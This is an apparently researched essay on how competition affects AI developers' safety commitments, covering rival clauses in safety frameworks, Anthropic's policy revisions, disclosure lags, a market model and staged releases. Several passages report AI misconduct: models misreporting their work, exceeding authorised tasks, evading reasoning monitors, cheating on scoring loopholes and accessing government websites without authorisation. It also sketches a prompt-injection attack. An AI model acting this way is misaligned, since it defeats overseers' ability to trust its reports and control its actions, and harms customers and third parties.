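### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the opposite case, a rival that takes too little care. It covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

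If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It sets four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
2. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

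Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the new framework appeared. The conditions rule out one outcome they feared, in which two companies use the clause to undercut each other in turn, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum level of caution for everyone else.

Suppose a rival's model answers half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's answers one in twenty. OpenAI might argue that answering one in four would add little to the overall risk, because anyone it turns away can go to the rival. If that were right, the clause would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards to that level. It doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves.

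It would be easiest to confirm what a rival has done if it released open weights, since anyone can download the model and test it. It would be much harder with a model the rival uses only internally, which the clause also covers. OpenAI's shorter explanation, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only systems a rival has released.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this assessment, so OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a competitor's release affected the assessment.

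OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in use in September 2026, but the company was preparing to replace it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 version. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework that OpenAI was still developing for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

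OpenAI has a separate document for meeting Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough, with no exception for what rivals have done. But OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* to define its own approach to the most serious risks, so the legal document doesn't cancel that framework's clause about rivals.

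Astra was a test of whether OpenAI would follow its own rules when they slowed it down. The company's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards instead of citing a careless rival. This is some evidence that the framework can slow a company down in a close race. But OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company would have been under pressure to stop some work even without a framework. OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach.

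### Anthropic's move away from a promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards that the company had to have in place before it trained or released models with certain capabilities. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy has since given rivals a much larger role:

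| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals can change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic does not train or release the model | It may lower its requirements if a rival passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
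| 3.0 (February 2026) to 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic explains in a published report whether the benefits justify the risks | It must delay in two situations that depend on its rivals |

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to be careful unless it could point to a careless rival. Under version 3, the strictest requirements apply only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic is therefore free to go ahead when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing, whereas version 2 required restraint in that case.

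Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

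In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low. But those tests did not prove that the risks were high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
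- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition only partly explains the rewrite. Anthropic could not have met the highest security standard even as a monopolist, and under the old policy it would have had to stop. It rejected that option because it expected other developers to continue.

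Some requirements apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### When Anthropic must delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, probably because AI is doing the research. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI.

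The appendix distinguishes these situations:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
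- **General uplevelling.** A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

Suppose that in January Anthropic finishes a model that could replace its whole research staff at an acceptable cost. It needs four more months of work before it can argue convincingly that the model won't contribute to a catastrophe. Whether it has to wait depends on what it knows about other companies:

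| What Anthropic knows | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will have such a model soon | Yes |
| One competitor has such a model and has clearly contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic's protection is as good |
| Two competitors have such models, but only one has clearly contained the risk | No |
| One competitor has such a model, and its safeguards are unknown | No |
| A careless competitor has such a model but also has one cheap, superior safeguard | No, but Anthropic must try to match that safeguard |

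Whether Anthropic has a duty to delay can change during the four months. If it starts out alone and learns in March that a careless rival will have a similar model in April, that duty ends with the work half done. The same pattern appears in the 2013 race model, where a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows.

If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers, it would not be highly capable by the policy's definition, so neither rule requiring a delay would apply. Anthropic would still have to protect against this use at least as well as it protects against simpler weapons today.

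The rule about careful competitors may seldom apply because it requires all of them to prove that their precautions are strong. If five competitors had such models and each independently had an 80% chance of proving this, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. If every developer promised to be as careful as the others, but only after the others had shown that they were careful, they could also all wait for someone else to go first and keep their promises without taking any precautions.

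Anthropic can delay even when the appendix doesn't require it to, as it clarified in version 3.1 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the argument that rivals already pose similar risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that can elect most of its members must approve the report too. If Anthropic also thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

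These checks make the excuse harder to use quietly, but they are all internal. The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

### Similar clauses at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also warned, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It presented some safeguards as recommendations to all developers, reasoning that they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause, which requires the company to confirm what a rival has done and announce its response.

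Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, defines risk in a way that depends on competitors' models. Meta promised to stop developing a model, or to keep it from release, depending on how far the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's would no longer be unique, so Meta could release a model it would otherwise have held back and would not need to invoke an exception.

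### The dispute over unilateral restraint

Defenders of these clauses argue that a careful company that stops alone loses influence without removing the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's changes, also thinks companies know too little about future AI to choose binding promises wisely. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions would be for policy and coordination. He thinks the new commitments still matter because they let outsiders verify more about the risks. The researcher known as davidad went further and argued that racing gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome.

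In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for taking almost any risk. He notes that version 2 of the policy let Anthropic lower its requirements only when a rival was already creating a serious danger, so that Anthropic would add little to it. Version 3 allows Anthropic to cross a dangerous threshold first, even if doing so adds a great deal of danger. Mowshowitz thinks this will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and future agreements harder to reach.

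Critics also object that people relied on the original promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said so in response to his complaint that Anthropic was advancing the frontier. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise.

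Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode renewed the criticism in October 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied that the policy needed flexibility and that Anthropic had often put safety before revenue. His examples included Anthropic's delay of several months before making its Mythos models generally available.

The defenders' argument depends on what happens after a careful company stops. In Gan's model, a firm that slows down alone still removes some of the risk, which suggests that unilateral restraint can help. But every firm in the model devotes the same share of its computing power to safety, so the model can't show whether the world would be worse off if a careless firm took the lead from a careful one. Anthropic's claim also assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it, and every developer is inclined to believe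 that about itself.

The critics have a stronger argument about credibility. In the game Askell and colleagues describe, a company cooperates only if it thinks its rival probably will too. A rival has little reason to trust a promise if only the company that made it can judge whether its conditions are met. But an unconditional promise is not much more reassuring if nobody expects the company to keep it. Habryka had opened a prediction market on whether the old policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, and the market's estimate had fallen to about 0%. Replacing that policy may therefore have reduced trust by less than its wording suggests.

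Anthropic's record on its non-binding goals is only partial evidence about its new approach. By January 2027, it planned to develop an internal method of breaking its own filters that was at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, nearly three months early. Setting public goals can evidently help a developer complete safety work. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to give up a launch, and a delay that made it lose a lead would be much stronger evidence. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and significantly harms its own interests by doing so.

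### Promises to publish test results

A developer can respond to a rival's precautions only if it knows about them. OpenAI's condition that it "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct and Anthropic's demand for "strong evidence" both depend largely on what other companies publish. In 2025, three leading developers released models without a timely system card or published none at all:

| Model | Release | System card |
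|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, six weeks later |

Google said it had not published a model card for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own card because it was not a frontier model. In its new *Preparedness Framework*, dated a day after GPT-4.1's launch, OpenAI promised to publish test results for "major deployments", but the company decides which deployments count as major.

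None of this proves that the companies skipped the tests themselves. Google could have finished its safety work in March and taken three weeks to write it up. The delays also don't show that competition caused them, although a company with close rivals has an extra reason to release a finished model before its card is ready.

Late model cards also weaken other companies' promises. If Grok 4 had been highly capable, Anthropic would have spent six weeks without xAI's own account of its safeguards. Unless Anthropic had strong evidence of them from elsewhere, its rule about careful competitors would not have required it to delay.

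Anthropic's current policy goes beyond system cards by covering some models it uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than any model it has already analysed in public. This could help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh identified, in which companies stop holding back because they can't see each other's unreleased models, but 30 days may be a long time when leads are so short. Several American and European laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes such disclosures less dependent on goodwill.

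### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. None of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or surpass people.

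The experts work mostly from public documents and companies' survey answers, so a secretive company can receive a lower grade than its precautions deserve, and one that ignores its own good policies may receive a higher grade than it deserves. The institute's position on AI could also make its panel stricter than another would be.

Even so, the grades suggest that the industry was far from meeting the conditions in Anthropic's appendix. A D grade is not strong evidence that a company could contain a catastrophic risk. If any of the five lowest-rated companies were about to build a highly capable model with its December 2025 practices, Anthropic would have no duty to match its more careful competitors before going ahead.

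## Evidence that competition can also raise safety

A developer that cuts testing saves time but may lose customers to a more careful rival. If an agent deletes a company's files or emails its payroll to a stranger, the company can switch to a competitor's model the same day, which it couldn't do if one developer had a monopoly. Competition can therefore reward care, at least when the people who pay for a model are also the ones it would harm.

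### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Businesses will pay to avoid unreliable agents, leaked data and chatbots that insult callers, but they have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a criminal hack an unrelated hospital. The hospital's patients may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A filter that stops the criminal may also turn away some legitimate customers.

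Some faults harm both a developer's customers and the people those customers serve. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. A travel agency whose AI agent did this might lose its own accounts along with its customers' passport numbers. A developer that fixed the fault to keep the agency's business would protect the travellers too.

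Customers' choices do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because attackers can also choose among models. The research group FAR.AI makes this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what it would cost an attacker to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If nine in ten customers moved to the best-protected model, its developer would earn more, but a criminal would still use the least protected one.

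### A model of firms that pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out when businesses that compete with one another would pay for safer AI. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model, and several firms use it in competing products. They might be travel agencies with booking chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays through fines or a damaged reputation. Events happen in this order:

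1. The provider chooses how much safety data, n, to train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own, k, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety data. The number β sets how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. Halving it takes twice as much data if β = 1 and four times as much if β = 0.5. The formula for this reduction comes from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The sum k + n^ρ is the firm's overall safety level.

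A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell similar products (0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). By Tsoy's formulas, a safety improvement that earns the first firm $100 costs the other $40. The first firm will pay up to $100 for the improvement, although the two together gain only $60. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would to maximise their joint profit.

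The next table applies the formulas to different numbers of firms, with β = 1 and a provider that does little safety work itself. A value of 100 is the level that two competing firms would choose.

| Number of firms | Safety level under competition | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
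| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Market welfare here means profits plus consumers' gains from the products, excluding any harm accidents do to consumers. Competition always produces more safety than the industry would choose, but each added firm lowers safety. With more rivals, each firm sells less and gains less from reducing its costs. The trend can reverse when there are very many firms. The provider's safety data helps all of them, so doing all the safety work may eventually become profitable for the provider.

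The provider tends to invest too little in safety data because it pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the firms it bargains with. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If the firms also train for safety, they fill the gap themselves at greater expense.

The effect of a minimum safety standard depends on who has to meet it. Suppose competition produces a safety level of 100, with 30 coming from the provider and 70 from each firm's own data. A minimum of 90 for finished products changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 raises every firm to 120. If a regulator instead makes the provider double its contribution to 60, each firm cuts its own to 40 and the total stays at 100. Tsoy does not find that weak rules lower safety, as they could in an earlier model with a single firm. Strict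 rules reduce profits, so some firms might stop using the model, or the provider might leave the market.

This is good evidence that competition among users of AI can create demand for safe models, but it is much weaker evidence about competition between developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding more providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that switching between them is difficult.

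The model also excludes catastrophic risks, and firms in it respond only to the harm they pay for. With β = 1, the safety level is proportional to the square root of b, so a firm that pays for a quarter of the damage its accidents cause chooses half the safety level it would choose if it paid for all of it. Fines could close that gap for ordinary accidents, but not for a disaster whose damage exceeds what the firm could ever pay.

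Tsoy assumes as well that more safety training never makes a model less useful. OpenAI has found that trade-off harder to avoid.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model gave up on tasks less often, but sometimes turned to outside tools even when using them could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

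Customers have reason to care about these faults. A law firm would not want an agent that emailed the other side without permission and then left this out of its report. OpenAI planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where many users would soon have run into such behaviour. Holding the model back was therefore compatible with OpenAI's commercial interests.

But OpenAI was under other pressure too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. None of these accounts mentions customers who threatened to leave or a rival whose model was safer. The delay also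 cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

The decision does show that a developer in a close race will sometimes withhold a nearly finished flagship. OpenAI lost ground by waiting. Between September and November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on an overall index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

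OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1.

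GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Customers would seldom notice either change. OpenAI disclosed both, strengthened its safeguards and launched the model anyway. This is what one would expect if the market rewarded reliability more when customers could see it. But OpenAI may not have known how to fix the hidden problems, and a company without rivals might also have launched the model.

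### Whether buyers respond to safety rankings

Customers can reward a safer model only if they can identify it. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But Google did best on prompt injection. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against two of its Gemini 4 models less than 3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported that attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 64.7% of the time. Prompt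 injection puts customers' own data at risk, so competition for customers evidently doesn't fix every fault that hurts them.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter to a business that uses agents all day. Gray Swan recommends aiming for "very close to 0%", according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

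Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It is too new to have had a measurable effect on sales, and earlier evidence is discouraging. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all general capability tests but trailed other frontier models on safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 with its "code red", so the model was evidently a serious commercial threat despite its safety results.

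Developers advertise safety. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", as Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the same launch that buyers really want to know the price per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the quality of the models' work and its low cost. GPT-6.2 Astra then had a lacklustre debut, although Gray Swan's tests later found that it had the lowest cheating rate. Buyers couldn't have known that in November, so whether the ranking helps the model now will be better evidence of whether they reward safety.

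Rankings can also confuse buyers by disagreeing. In October, the Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, which put Claude Opus 5.5 first with an 11% chance of cheating. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, so any OpenAI model in that ranking scored 39% or worse. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's models took the first four places. But the two groups used different tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after CheatBench. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. Some businesses may therefore prefer a cheaper model with better instructions.

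Buyers may also question the testers' independence. Gray Swan sells safety testing to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Google and xAI each had a model near the bottom for cheating, so being a client evidently doesn't guarantee a good score.

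Researchers could measure the tracker's influence with data from marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily. They would compare models with similar prices and abilities but very different safety scores, and check whether customers switched after the scores came out. Developers might also respond to the scores, but customers would be safer only if developers made their models more honest in general instead of training them for the published tests.

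### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long used the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a careful developer can set an example its rivals feel pressure to match. The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Other companies later published their own, which share many of the same elements, but their approaches differ. METR notes, for example, that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields.

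Government pressure may also explain why companies published frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and Meta released its framework in February 2025, the month of the next summit. Legal deadlines came later, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI published its first framework before the Seoul summit, which makes it the strongest example of one company following another.

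A company can copy a rival's safety framework without adopting the same precautions. According to the same index, even the fuller frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already judged that Meta's threshold for taking action was too high and that xAI did not specify what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. Companies may also copy each other's exceptions. Anthropic added an exception in October 2024 that allowed it to respond to careless rivals, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own exceptions within about six months.

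Developers seem to compete for a reputation for safety. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that makes this claim has a reason to avoid an embarrassing accident. But if rivals treat a pause as proof of poor safeguards, companies may also find it harder to admit that they need one.

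### Prices, access and concentrated power

Competition has benefits besides any effect on safety, and policies that weakened it would put them at risk. OpenAI cut its basic prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, after Google had offered a cheaper model with a higher overall score. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24, according to Mynavi News. Better engineering would have lowered costs even without competitors, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings.

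Lower prices let schools, small businesses and people in poorer countries use models they could not otherwise afford. Open weights widen access further because companies can run the models on their own computers and outsiders can study them. Open-weight models also carry more risk. iAfrica reports that they were generally easier to manipulate than closed models in Gray Swan's tests.

The model of competing travel agencies gives a rough idea of how price and safety can conflict. With the numbers in the table, going from five firms to two would raise each firm's safety level by a quarter, but it would also raise the firm's profit per sale by about 86%, at its customers' expense. These figures are for businesses that use AI, so they can't be applied directly to the companies that build it.

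Competition also limits the power of any one developer. If only one company could build the most capable models, it would decide who could use them and on what terms, and a customer or government that objected would have no alternative. Outsiders would also find its safety work harder to judge without a similar company to compare it with. With rivals in the market, the public also loses less when one company holds a model back. In October, customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra could go to another developer instead of waiting for OpenAI.

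Rules can slow development without reducing the number of developers. If every company waited three months before releasing its next model, customers would lose three months of improvements, but the companies could still compete on price with their existing models. An expensive licence would be more likely to concentrate power, since OpenAI and Google could afford it more easily than a start-up. The loss from a slower market therefore depends heavily on whether the rules delay everyone or keep some competitors out.

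## Limits that developers place on who may use a model

A developer can limit public use of its model even when no law or agreement with its rivals requires it to. It can release the model in stages, offer it only to users it has vetted, refuse or reroute dangerous requests, or keep the model for its own staff. Any of these limits can reduce the developer's sales. How much protection they give depends largely on whether people can get the same ability elsewhere.

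### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions, and the larger ones wrote more coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. OpenAI therefore released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

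OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave it time to study each version before releasing the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. However, the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text.

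By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Later in August, a team at Brown University published its own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to copy. Computing for their copy cost about $50,000, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT 2*.

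OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. That doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because the Brown copy was available for the last part of the delay. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

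The limit lasted that long partly because others cooperated. The team that built Grover, a similar model, also held back its largest versions, as did Hugging Face. OpenAI had no ChatGPT subscribers at the time who might leave for a rival while they waited. A nine-month delay would be much more expensive today, when Anthropic can release three new versions of Claude Opus in that time.

A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

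### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme as an urgent attempt to use these abilities for defence before they spread to less careful actors.

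Anthropic chose partners for Project Glasswing based on how much damage an attack on them could do. It added about 150 organisations on 2 June and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

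The timing of Fable 5's release is surprising because Anthropic had written on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company released the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails. She told Axios that the filters were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would catch some legitimate work. The filters may therefore have been strong enough but not yet precise. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, since OpenAI was already selling a model with similar hacking skills, but that doesn't prove the rival model determined the date.

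The restriction on the model as a whole therefore lasted nine weeks, while the one on its most dangerous skills has lasted eight months so far. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the current version only to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that US export controls also led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time in June.

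Anthropic has gradually let more people use its models' cybersecurity skills. In October, it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. It had already let every user of Opus 5, a less capable model, search source code for flaws, but still blocked searches of compiled programs. Attackers more often need to search compiled programs because they seldom have the source code.

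### OpenAI's programme for security workers

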